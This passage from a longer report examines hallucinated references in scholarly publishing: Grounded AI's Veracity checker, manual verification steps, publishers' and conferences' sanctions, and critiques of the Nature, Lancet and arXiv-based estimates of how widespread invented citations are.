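| SciFlow, with Max Planck and Helmholtz | Writing platform | March 2026 | Integration announced; two pilot customers |
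| ScholarOne | Submission system | September 2026 | Integration announced |
| Editorial Manager | Alchemist Review | November 2026 | Available; announcement does not name Grounded AI |

IOP Publishing has the best-documented deployment because its head of research integrity has described it publicly since the first announcement. Hum announced in December 2025 that the publisher was "exploring" broader use, but in the same announcement described a new agreement that extends coverage to most of its proprietary journals. By July 2026, Eggleton wrote of the submission checks as already introduced, but she did not say how many journals had them.

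Much less is public about the pilots. Hum said that Oxford University Press would start with a limited set of journal content and would work with ScholarOne to extract manuscripts and return the results. Hum later announced that IEEE, the engineering society, had begun its pilot. It also reported that the American Society for Microbiology planned to test the product on two of its 16 journals, with a custom connection built by the software company ChronosHub. None of the three appears to have published its results or said whether it kept the product after the pilot. Announcements can stay online after a pilot ends, so these don't show that the three organizations still use the product.

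An integration can take a long time, as it has with ScholarOne. Silverchair and Hum announced a partnership to connect Alchemist Review with ScholarOne in March 2025. Six months later, Simis wrote that Hum was still developing integration with systems such as ScholarOne. Hum's FAQ, which must date from late 2025 or later because it mentions a Google model from that time, describes a working feed from ScholarOne, but editors still read the results outside ScholarOne. If the direct connection with Veracity, announced in September 2026, follows a similar course, journals may wait a while for a working check.

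### Eleven customers, and the time they save

In an undated summary of the Beilstein press release, Knowledgespeak reports that eleven academic publishers and software vendors use Veracity, but it doesn't name them. The table above also has eleven organizations that have announced work with Grounded AI, made up of seven publishers and, counting Hum, four software companies. The match is probably a coincidence, since some of this work consists of pilots or integrations that may not have started when the press release appeared.

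The number is also a poor measure of how many journals use the tool. One software company may account for dozens of journals, while a large publisher may be testing the tool on two. If Grounded AI counts both Hum and the publishers that use Alchemist Review, the same manuscripts appear twice. A count of manuscripts checked per month would be much more informative, but Grounded AI does not appear to have published one.

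Claims that the tools save time are common, but most include no numbers. The Beilstein announcement said that Veracity would save editors time, and in March 2026 Morley said the same of the SciFlow integration. In September 2025, Simis made the most specific claim, that Alchemist Review cuts decision times by 20–40%. She was writing for Hum about the product as a finalist for an industry award. She did not say which journals achieved this, how many manuscripts they handled or what they compared. The figure also covers the whole product, including summaries and the chat assistant, so it cannot show how much time the reference checks save.

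Reference-checking software may add to an editor's work. An editor who previously checked no references now has flags to investigate. This may improve the manuscript and help the publisher avoid a later retraction, but it takes the editor more time. The claim that the software saves time is fair only for journals whose staff already checked references by hand. A useful trial would record how many minutes staff spend on each manuscript with and without the tool, and how many confirmed problems they find.

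### Why submissions produce more flags than published papers

Shockman says Veracity's flags are about ten times as frequent in submissions as in published papers. If that is right, a publisher should expect far more flags at submission than studies of published papers would suggest. The tenfold difference does not measure the share of invalid references that journals remove before publication, which independent evidence suggests is far below nine in ten.

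Veracity can flag a reference to a real work because of a typing error, a missing DOI or odd formatting. Submitted manuscripts contain more of these problems than published papers, since copy-editors fix many of them, so Veracity would raise more flags on submissions even if both groups contained equally many invented works. A paper published today may also have reached the journal a year ago, when hallucinated references were rarer. Authors often send a rejected manuscript to a second or third journal, so a single bad reference list can appear several times among submissions but at most once in print. Grounded AI does not appear to have published the figures behind the comparison of submissions with published papers, or said whether both groups came from the same journals.

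The best independent evidence comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of cited works in large databases and measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models became common. This let them estimate the rate of hallucinated references across many papers without judging each one. Among 30,981 manuscripts that moderators of the preprint server arXiv had rejected, the estimated rate was 2.2% of references by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, nearly 79% of the non-existent references passed moderation, because arXiv accepts most of what it receives.

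Zhao and colleagues also traced the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references. About 85% of the hallucinated references were still there, so journals had evidently done little to correct them. Most of these papers probably went through review before publishers introduced automated checks, so the figure is weak evidence of how well such checks work.

A rough calculation shows how much of Shockman's ratio these findings could explain. Suppose a journal accepts 30% of submissions, rejected manuscripts have 4.5 times as many invalid references as accepted ones, and 85% of the invalid references in accepted manuscripts survive to publication. If the average accepted manuscript has one invalid reference, the average submission has 3.45 (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4.5) and the average published paper has 0.85. The rate in submissions would then be about four times the rate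 in published papers. If the journal rejected almost everything, the ratio would still be only a little over five.

The calculation uses numbers from preprint servers, and arXiv's moderators look for different things from a journal's editors. Journals may well reject manuscripts with invented references more selectively, which would raise the ratio. But formatting errors, timing and repeated submissions could easily explain much of the gap between four and ten. Grounded AI could largely settle the question by following a set of manuscripts from submission to rejection or publication and having someone check the flags by hand at the start and the end.

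## Checking a flagged reference by hand and deciding what to do

A flag is only a warning, so someone has to check whether the cited work exists before the journal acts. This is fairly simple, but deciding what to do next is harder because publishers disagree about how much an invented reference should count against a paper.

### Looking for the cited work

Naddaf and Quill print a flowchart of the routine that *Nature*'s news team followed when it checked publications by hand. An editor can do the same with a web browser:

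1. Follow the link or DOI in the reference. If it opens the cited work, go on to the next reference.
2. If it doesn't, search the web for the title.
3. If the search fails, open the cited journal's archive and look in the stated volume, at the stated pages.
4. If the work is not there either, record the reference as invalid. If the archive is closed, record "unable to check".

The DOI in a reference has to lead to the cited work, not just to a real article. The DOI in the Zhang reference on thyroid nodules does lead to a real article, and a hurried checker could easily stop there. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) recommends comparing the DOI, title, authors and venue whenever a tool reports a reference as missing or mismatched.

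It helps to search the web for the exact title first, then for a few distinctive words with an author's surname, since a chatbot may have reworded the title. A useful result is a record of the work itself, such as the publisher's page or a library catalogue entry, rather than another paper's reference list.

Morley considers checking the journal's archive the most effective way to disprove a journal reference. One of his examples credits Jamaldeen and others with a review of hearing loss in kidney disease, in the *Journal of Nephrology*, volume 35, issue 1, pages 11–21. A checker would open that issue's table of contents and see which article covers page 11. If it is a different article, the reference is wrong as printed, though it is still worth searching the journal's site in case the author mistyped the volume. Some journals use article numbers instead of pages, so for the Holder reference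 the checker would look up article 2389 in volume 12 of *Nature Communications*.

"Unable to check" should remain a separate result. The *Nature* team could not settle 13 of the 100 publications it examined, and labelling such cases "valid" or "invalid" would penalise authors for gaps in the checker's library subscriptions.

### Real works that are hard to find

Many searches fail because a title has been translated. An author who cites a Portuguese article in an English paper may translate its title, while the journal's website lists only the original. Searching for the author, year and volume avoids the problem, as does translating the title back. Articles in regional journals are also hard to find, because databases cover these journals poorly and the journals' own websites may hold only recent issues. *Nature*'s team could not resolve some references, including articles in regional journals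 in languages other than English. A librarian or a colleague who reads the language may do better than another web search.

A preprint's title often changes before a journal publishes it, and sometimes its list of authors does too. Taylor & Francis, in its *Citations* policy, tells authors to cite the published version if there is one. A careless author may add the new journal and year but keep the old title, which makes the reference look just like a chimeric one. The preprint's page often links to the published article, so a checker can quickly confirm that they are the same work. The Taylor & Francis policy also lets authors cite accepted articles as "In Press" or "Forthcoming", and these have no volume or page numbers to look up yet.

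Some physics and chemistry journals use reference styles that leave out article titles, which also makes checking harder because the checker has to start with the journal, volume and page.

A missing DOI means little for older works, and a wrong one may not be the author's fault. One commenter on Retraction Watch's report about fabricated references suspects that publishers and PubMed Central add many identifiers using software that matches references too loosely. An editor can check whether a wrong DOI was added later by looking at the manuscript as the author submitted it.

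### Sorting the results

Most checked references fall into one of five groups.

| Result | What the checker finds | What it suggests about the rest of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human slip | The work exists, but a detail such as the year or journal is wrong | Very little |
| Wrong identifier | The work exists as described, but the DOI is dead or leads elsewhere | Little, unless the list has many of them |
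| Chimeric reference | No such work exists, but its parts come from real publications | The author probably did not read what they cite; check the whole list |
| No trace | Neither the web nor an open archive has the work or anything close to it | Much the same, unless the source is very obscure |
| Undecidable | The checker can't get into the archive or read the language | Nothing until the author supplies a copy |

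A reference to a real paper with the wrong authors doesn't fit this scheme well. The Gofflot reference isn't invalid, because the article exists, but a typing error couldn't have given it the author list from a 2007 paper on the brain. If the 2007 paper also appears elsewhere in the same reference list, somebody may have merged the two entries while editing. Otherwise, a language model is a likelier explanation.

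Researchers who study chatbots define hallucinated references differently. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* counts a reference as hallucinated if the work does not exist or if at least two of the title, first author and year are wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* uses the term only when no corresponding publication can be found, and calls other faulty references inaccurate. The rosacea paper's definition is more useful to an editor because it separates works that are cited wrongly from works that cannot be found, but it depends on the checker recognising which work a badly garbled reference describes.

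Two people who follow a written rule will usually reach the same answer. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study in neurocritical care, two raters agreed on 286 of 300 AI-generated references. Agreement may be lower for manuscripts by human authors, which probably contain more ambiguous cases.

The number of invalid references matters as much as their type. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the audit of biomedical papers described earlier, told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. One paper had 18 fabricated references out of 30. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) mentions a paper on bowel surgery with 12 out of 14, and it is hard to see how anybody could have written that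 paper from its sources.

The editor should also read the sentence that cites the missing work, because the argument may fail if that work was the only support for a key assumption. A missing reference for a familiar background fact does little harm. Sometimes the sentence also leads back to a real source. *Retraction Watch*'s "Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references" describes an editorial that paraphrased an article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but credited it to other people. Baak recognised the article as hers, "but not the author team".

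Before deciding, the editor can ask the author for a copy of the cited work. An author who has read it can usually produce it, even if it is an obscure report that no database holds. If the author offers a different reference instead, the editor still does not know where the original one came from.

### What publishers do with submissions

The policies below come mostly from brief statements that publishers gave to Naddaf and Quill or to Retraction Watch. IOP Publishing's comes from its own policy page.

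| Publisher | Response to invented references in a submission |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Taylor & Francis | Same as Sage; usually rejects if more than a small proportion of references are affected or the manuscript's overall integrity suffers |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues; its response to serious ones is unclear |
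| IOP Publishing | Usually rejects it, and may impose further sanctions |

Springer Nature has the strictest position of the four large publishers. Taylor & Francis leaves the most to judgement, since it doesn't define a "small proportion". If two references in a list of 40 are invented, editors could reasonably disagree about whether that 5% is small. Taylor & Francis's *Misconduct* page also lists inaccurate AI-generated references among inappropriate uses of AI, so even an author who gets a chance to revise has broken the rules.

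IOP Publishing exempts typing errors in references to real papers and "administrative mistakes" that mix up two existing papers. The exemption is sensible but will be awkward to apply. A chimeric reference can look exactly like such a mix-up, and an author who used a chatbot has an incentive to call it one.

Individual journals can be much stricter than their publishers. Alison Johnston, a political scientist at Oregon State University, co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, a Taylor & Francis journal. She told Naddaf and Quill that in January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references. She does not let the authors resubmit those manuscripts.

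Johnston finds suspicious references with iThenticate, a plagiarism checker, and then checks them by hand. The software compares a manuscript's text with published work, including other papers' reference lists. A genuine reference will often match a published one almost word for word, while an invented one may match only in parts. Her figure covers only one month at one journal, so the share may well differ elsewhere.

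### Conferences and arXiv

The program chairs of ACL 2026, the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, say in a statement that their final checks found over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature. Software flagged suspect references, and senior members of the program committee then reviewed each one to confirm that the work did not exist. The chairs rejected the papers, even though some authors might already have made travel plans. Under a later update, affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

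The ACL chairs treat an invented reference as a breach of ethics whether a person or a language model wrote it. The rule is easier to apply because nobody has to prove where the reference came from. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also holds authors responsible for whatever their language models produce. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, has been less decisive. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post, cites an analysis that found at least 53 accepted papers with hallucinated references, and interprets the NeurIPS board's statement as a sign that the board did not know what to do about them.

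The preprint server arXiv penalizes authors as well as their papers when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output, such as hallucinated references or chatbot remarks left in the text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty on X in a statement quoted by 404 Media. Authors are banned for a year, and afterwards may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Dietterich reasons that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper".

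Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a somewhat milder system to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. In "a number of cases" (apparently not all), they must then submit peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. Co-authors normally share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. arXiv would not suspend thousands of people for one bad paper from a large collaboration, but would leave the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance.

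The "incontrovertible" standard is hard to meet with a reference, because a missing paper does not prove how the reference arose, whereas a leftover chatbot remark clearly shows that a model wrote part of the text. arXiv would have a stronger case with several invented references than with one. The ban is also hard to enforce, which is the main criticism and appears in the headline of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Zhao and colleagues estimate that most non-existent references had passed arXiv's moderation, which somewhat supports this criticism, although the estimate predates the penalty.

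### Correcting or retracting a published paper

Once a paper is published, the journal can correct it, attach an expression of concern or retract it. Palgrave, a Springer Nature imprint, sets out the usual test in its *Editorial Policies*. The editor can correct an error that affects a paper's accuracy but does not substantially invalidate its conclusion. Retraction is for errors that substantially undermine the paper's interpretation or conclusion.

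The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many publishers follow, revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the new grounds for retraction include misrepresentation, such as undisclosed AI involvement, and serious concerns about who is accountable for the research. Eggleton, who helped edit the new version, says the guidelines also cover citation manipulation.

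These grounds fit some hallucinated references better than others. Undisclosed AI use would not apply if the author declared that a chatbot had formatted the references. Citation manipulation usually means inflating someone's citation count, which a reference to a nonexistent paper doesn't do. In many cases the editor will instead have to judge whether the paper is still reliable.

A journal can publish an expression of concern to warn readers while it investigates. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists COPE's criteria, which include credible concerns with inconclusive evidence, an ongoing institutional investigation, and authors who cannot immediately supply information the journal has requested. The last criterion fits an author who needs time to find a missing source. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) tell editors to retract as soon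 as they are confident that a paper is seriously flawed, and to publish an expression of concern if that decision takes time.

The *International Dental Journal* corrected the paper that cited a garbled version of Guillaume Cabanac's preprint. Cabanac reported the reference in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and in March the journal changed it to cite the actual preprint. Brett Duane, a co-author of the dental paper, told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to help find relevant references and had checked them all independently. He said this one had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions.

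A correction seems proportionate for one bad reference in a paper about estimating the carbon emissions of dental practices. The explanation is less satisfying, because a thorough check should have caught a reference to a *Nature* article that did not exist. The correction also does not settle whether the preprint was a suitable source, since Cabanac's work has little to do with dentistry.

Some journals have retracted papers in more serious cases. *PLOS ONE* retracted a study in which 18 of the 76 references were hallucinated, according to Resnik and Hosseini. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026) reports that 23% of the publisher MDPI's retractions in 2025 involved ethical violations over citations, mostly citation manipulation. Some of these papers had irrelevant or non-existent references, but MDPI does not give a separate figure for them.

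### How strict to be

Cabanac thinks a paper with hallucinated references does not belong in the literature, and compares it to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". He wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly and then decide between correction and retraction. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of JAMA journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary that Retraction Watch describes, they argue that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that retractions might make others more careful.

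Chris Graf of Springer Nature allows for honest mistakes. Some authors have documented what went wrong, such as a translation tool altering their text, and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. In those cases the publisher corrects the paper. But Graf says these references more often reflect broader problems with the content. Eggleton also wants editors to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate manipulation, though she notes that every author she questions blames carelessness. Neither is especially lenient, and both work for publishers that are strict about submissions. They mainly object to deciding before anyone has looked at the evidence.

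The disagreement is partly about what one invented reference shows about a paper. If the author never read the sources, the rest of the paper is suspect too. But if a chatbot corrupted one entry while formatting an otherwise sound list, the problem may be limited to that entry. Checking the other references helps to distinguish these cases, at least roughly.

Strictness is easier to defend before publication. A rejected author can usually correct the reference list and submit elsewhere, while a retraction removes findings that other researchers may already rely on. Of the 2,810 papers in Topaz's audit, about 2,560 had only one or two fabricated references, and Bauchner and Rivara's rule would mean retracting them. Topaz thinks correction may be more proportionate for such papers if the references are incidental to the main findings. His group also used AI to identify the references, so a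 journal would need to check each one by hand before acting. A journal would also need to check by hand before applying Johnston's ban on resubmission, because a false positive would bar an innocent author from resubmitting.

Even a lenient journal should correct the paper publicly. Mohammad Hosseini says this applies even when the reference did not affect the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI. He and Resnik also warn against "stealth corrections", in which a journal changes a paper without telling readers. Silent changes would make it impossible to notice when an author keeps making the same mistake.

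### When an invalid reference is misconduct

Research misconduct is a more serious charge than poor scholarship. United States federal policy defines it as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. An institution must show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must make this more likely than not.

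Resnik and Hosseini used to think that hallucinated references fell outside this definition. They now argue that such a reference can count as fabrication if a generative AI tool produced it, it served as data, and the researcher did not check the tool's output.

The argument depends mostly on the condition about data. A US government definition describes research data as factual material necessary to validate findings. Most references don't meet that definition, because they give credit or background. But in a review article or a study of publication patterns, the cited papers are the material under study. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review of a drug's side effects in which five of 100 articles report a particular reaction. If a chatbot invented those five articles, the author has in effect fabricated the finding.

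Resnik and Hosseini deal with intent through recklessness, which a 2024 US Public Health Service rule defines as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Chatbots are well known to invent references, so an author who doesn't check the references they supply is indifferent to a known risk. Resnik and Hosseini concede that institutions have rarely found misconduct based on recklessness alone.

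They also answer two objections. The first is that this stretches a definition written long before language models, and they reply that old rules often have to cover new technology. The second is that institutions would receive more allegations than they could handle. They reply that most hallucinated references do not serve as data, and that they are not asking anyone to audit the old literature.

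The argument is persuasive for systematic reviews, where inventing a source is very close to inventing a result. It is weaker for narrative reviews, in which many references only provide context. Resnik and Hosseini also cite the European Union's definition of research data, which covers documents "other than scientific publications" and so seems to exclude the publications a review collects. They do not address this problem.

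The dental paper would probably not qualify, because the garbled reference pointed to a real preprint and, by Duane's account, did not affect the conclusions. Review articles are a bigger concern because their references are more likely to count as data, and Topaz's group found a fabrication rate 57% higher in reviews than in other papers.

A journal can act without deciding whether the researcher committed misconduct. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that this decision is a matter for the researcher's institution. The editor can correct or retract the paper because it is unreliable. If the references look like data, the editor can also send the institution the results of the manual check.

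## The Nature estimate of papers with invalid references

The estimate that made Grounded AI widely known comes from a news feature in the 2 April 2026 issue of *Nature*. Naddaf and Quill call it a "rough estimate" and explain most of the method, so readers can redo the arithmetic and look for weak points. Some later papers cite the four-page feature under a different title, "Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature".

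### From 4,000 publications to 100

Grounded AI randomly sampled more than 4,000 works published in 2025 by Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. It took the same number from each publisher for each month. The works came from Crossref and from Europe PMC, an archive of open-access biomedical articles. They covered all the publishers' subjects and included book chapters and conference papers.

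After Veracity flagged doubtful references, Grounded AI gave each publication a risk score based on how many references had major issues and how likely AI was to have caused them. The company judged that likelihood using its 20,000 AI-written papers.

*Nature*'s news team checked the 100 publications with the highest scores by hand. It found that 65 contained at least one invalid reference and that 22 cited only real works. The other 13 were unclear.

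The feature does not give the exact sample size, but if the 60 groups (five publishers over 12 months) were equal in size, the total would be a multiple of 60. A sample of 4,020 or 4,080 fits the published estimate, while 4,140 would give just under 110,000. This assumes that Grounded AI dropped no publications after drawing the sample and that the world total, which the feature gives as "7 million or so", was exactly 7 million.

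### The arithmetic

If 65 of 4,000 publications have an invalid reference, the rate is 1.625%, which gives about 114,000 when applied to 7 million publications. With a sample of 4,100, the result is about 111,000. Naddaf and Quill's "more than 110,000" fairly describes either result.

With 65 cases in a random sample of 4,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 2.1%, or roughly 90,000 to 145,000 publications. This interval accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for mistakes in the method or differences between the five publishers and all others. If all 13 unclear publications also had an invalid reference, the count would be 78 and the estimate about 137,000.

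The feature's opening summary more cautiously refers to "tens of thousands" of publications that might include invalid references generated by AI. Naddaf and Quill do not explain why this is lower than 110,000. The larger figure probably counts publications with invalid references of any cause, while the smaller one allows for some references that AI did not generate.

### The papers nobody checked

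The estimate's biggest weakness is that *Nature* checked only 100 publications. Veracity had found a few hundred others with some risk of hallucinated references, and the estimate assumes that none of them contained any.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives some idea of how much this could miss. The researchers used software to find 2,950 computational-linguistics conference papers with at least one suspicious reference, then checked each one by hand. All ten papers with nine or more suspicious references contained a hallucinated one, compared with 14% of papers with two suspicious references and 5% of papers with one. But papers with one or two were so common that checking only those with three or more would have found 96 of the 295 affected papers.

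Suppose Grounded AI had 300 more publications at some risk, and 5% to 14% of them contained an invalid reference. That would add about 16 to 43 publications to the 65 and raise the estimate to between 140,000 and 190,000. This range is rough because Veracity searches more widely than the conference researchers' title matching did, so a larger share of its flags could be right.

Morley went further in a post on the Hacker News forum the day after the feature appeared, putting the number of affected papers from 2025 in the "hundreds of thousands". An estimate of even 200,000 would require about 115 affected publications in the sample, 50 more than *Nature* confirmed, so one in six of the hypothetical 300 would have to contain an invalid reference. That is quite possible, but Grounded AI does not appear to have published a check of those 300. Morley may also have had a looser definition in mind,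 having written of "fake/frankenstein citations" in the post and used the Frankenstein label for a real paper with the wrong authors.

The risk score could also have caused some invalid references to be missed, because it ranked publications higher if their errors looked like AI errors. A publication with an invented reference that did not look like an AI error might not have reached the top 100.

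### Five publishers standing in for the rest

Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that the true number is almost certainly higher, because large publishers have more resources for checking references than small ones. The evidence on whether small publishers do worse is mixed. In biomedical journals, Zhao and colleagues found markedly more hallucinated references in the tenth of journals with the lowest scientific impact, markedly fewer in the top tenth, and no clear pattern in between. Topaz, who led the audit of biomedical papers, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers. A publisher's size may therefore matter less than how carefully its journals review papers.

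Equal sampling gives Sage the same weight as Elsevier, which publishes far more. The estimate would be too high for the five as a group if the larger publishers had lower rates, and too low if they had higher ones. The *Nature* team saw no clear trend across publishers, and each of the five had more than five publications with references that the manual checks could not validate. The average was only 13 confirmed cases per publisher, too few for a useful ranking. The feature does not give the count for each publisher, so outsiders can't redo the weighting.

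Using Europe PMC probably skewed the sample towards biomedicine, though the feature does not report by how much. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in computer science and the social sciences, so a sample with more papers from those fields would probably have produced a higher estimate.

The estimate could instead be too high if the 7 million publications include some without references, such as short editorials, but Grounded AI sampled only publications with reference lists. If a tenth of all publications had no references, for example, the estimate would drop from 114,000 to about 102,000. A few of the 65 publications may also cite real works that the checkers failed to find, although the checkers should have put most of these cases in the "unclear" category.

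Grounded AI probably also avoided errors from references garbled in PDF extraction by using reference lists from Crossref and full text from Europe PMC. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier estimate of 17% because of such errors. The *Nature* estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high, mainly because of the unchecked papers.

### Whether AI wrote the references

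Invalid references existed before ChatGPT. Tay investigated a reference that looked like a typical hallucination and found papers, apparently from 2019 and 2021, that cited it. Google Scholar can create an entry for a work just because another paper cites it, and the next author may copy that entry without looking for the work itself.

Sakai and colleagues found a more recent example. Google Scholar lists a 2024 conference paper by Chen, Kumar and Yang on getting language models to ignore their safety rules. The paper does not exist, but at least two other papers cite it. A language model may have invented the reference, but an author could then have copied it from Google Scholar by hand. Even if that author never used AI, they would still have cited a paper without reading it, which is a problem.

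Morley blames AI because the errors of 2025 differ from earlier ones, but the *Nature* sample cannot confirm this. Grounded AI ranked the publications partly by how much their errors looked like AI errors, so the errors in the top 100 were bound to look like AI errors. A similar sample from 2021, ranked and checked in the same way, would have been a much better test.

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) made that kind of comparison on a smaller scale in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*. They ran the same software on the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, then checked the flagged references by hand. They found no "mysterious" references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of the 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no authors disclosed using it for references. The web address in one real reference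 ended with a ChatGPT tag, though the paper's authors had declared using AI only for grammar.

Zhao and colleagues estimated from the wording of abstracts how much authors in each arXiv subfield used language models. Subfields with more use tended to have more hallucinated references (the correlation was 0.44), and so did individual papers with more use. This does not prove that AI wrote the references, because careless authors might both use AI more and check references less. But together with the sharp rise after 2023, it makes AI the most likely cause of most of the increase. These studies cannot show which of *Nature*'s 65 publications contain references written by AI.

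### Who had an interest in the result

Springer Nature publishes *Nature* and was one of the five publishers in the sample. Naddaf and Quill state that the news team is editorially independent of the publisher. They also disclose that Digital Science, where Weber-Boer works, is part of the Holtzbrinck Publishing Group, the majority shareholder of Springer Nature. Nothing indicates that these ties affected the results, but without separate counts for each publisher, readers cannot compare Springer Nature with its competitors.

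Grounded AI has a more direct interest, because it sells reference checks to publishers and a bigger problem makes its product more attractive. In an article for Research Information, Morley warned that journals will "be punished for fake or inaccurate citations" and recommended the kind of automated check that his company sells.

The division of work limited how much this interest could affect the estimate. Grounded AI drew the sample and ranked the publications, but *Nature*'s journalists decided which references were invalid. If Veracity flagged too many sound references, it would have filled some of the 100 places with publications that had no invalid references, lowering the count. An unrepresentative sample could have raised the count, and outsiders can't rule this out because the feature doesn't list the publications.

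All five publishers told Naddaf and Quill that they would investigate the flagged publications. Taylor & Francis said its ethics team was already looking into some of them, which suggests that the publisher had identified those papers independently of Veracity.

### The Lancet audit

Topaz began his audit after a journal asked about a reference in a paper he had polished with an AI tool. The tool had inserted a source that did not exist, he told Bove (2026) in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*.

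His group's research letter appeared in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. It covers 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 and held in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the system looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the official record with the reference as printed. If the two didn't match, it applied filters to remove false positives and searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The group counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four listed the work, and as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier.

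The group found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 (about 0.04%) in 2023 to one in 458 (about 0.22%) in 2025, and to one in 277 (about 0.36%) in the first seven weeks of 2026.

News reports also mention a twelvefold increase, which is easy to confuse with these figures. It refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). That number rose from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. A paper with 18 fabricated references adds 18 to the count of fabricated references but only one to the count of affected papers.

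The audit probably missed most fabricated references because it checked only those with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the 125.6 million references, according to HealthDay (2026). An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could catch it only if someone had attached another paper's identifier to the reference. One commenter on Retraction Watch's report found a materials-science article with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit did not cover this article because it is not in PubMed Central, but the example shows that an audit of this kind can miss even crude fakes.

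The group reported a precision of 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may not be fabricated. It did not measure recall, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about the AI system. The group validated the system on 500 records, but she wanted to know more about how it assessed and corrected errors.

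Topaz's group does not claim that AI wrote all the fabricated references. It also found signs of paper mills. For example, two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers had 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. Changes in what PubMed Central indexes could also have contributed to the rise.

The group's timing argument is weaker than it looks. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the researchers reason that papers take 100 to 200 days to publish, so AI-assisted ones would have appeared in large numbers from mid-2024. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and adding 200 days gives only mid-2023, so the argument works if authors didn't widely use chatbots until late 2023. Zhao and colleagues, who also saw the steepest rise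 from mid-2024, suggest another explanation: by then, AI search and research assistants had begun to supply references automatically.

### The estimate of 146,932 references

Zhao and colleagues first looked for each cited title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which together matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, leaving 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

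The estimate is the rise in unmatched titles above the baseline from before language models. If 1% of titles had no match in those years and 1.27% had none in August 2025, the estimated rate of hallucinated references would be 0.27%, which was the actual estimate for PubMed Central. The estimates were 0.21% for the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN, which hosts working papers mostly in the social sciences and law.

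These rates correspond to about 12,700 hallucinated references in August 2025 across the four collections. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for 2025 by assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. The last few digits mean very little because nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only a tenth of the papers.

The method depends on the baseline staying the same. If authors began to cite more works that databases cover badly, the method would count the increase as hallucination. Papers from 2025 also cite many very recent works, some of which the databases may not have indexed yet. The Google Scholar search should have limited both problems, but the researchers accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so an invented reference that had already spread between papers would pass.

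### Conferences

Studies of computer-science conferences give higher rates than the *Nature* estimate. In computational linguistics, Sakai and colleagues found that the number of affected papers rose from 20 to 275, reaching 2.6% of papers in 2025. The share was 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year. They checked only references that mentioned arXiv or a computational-linguistics conference, so they would usually have missed an invented journal article.

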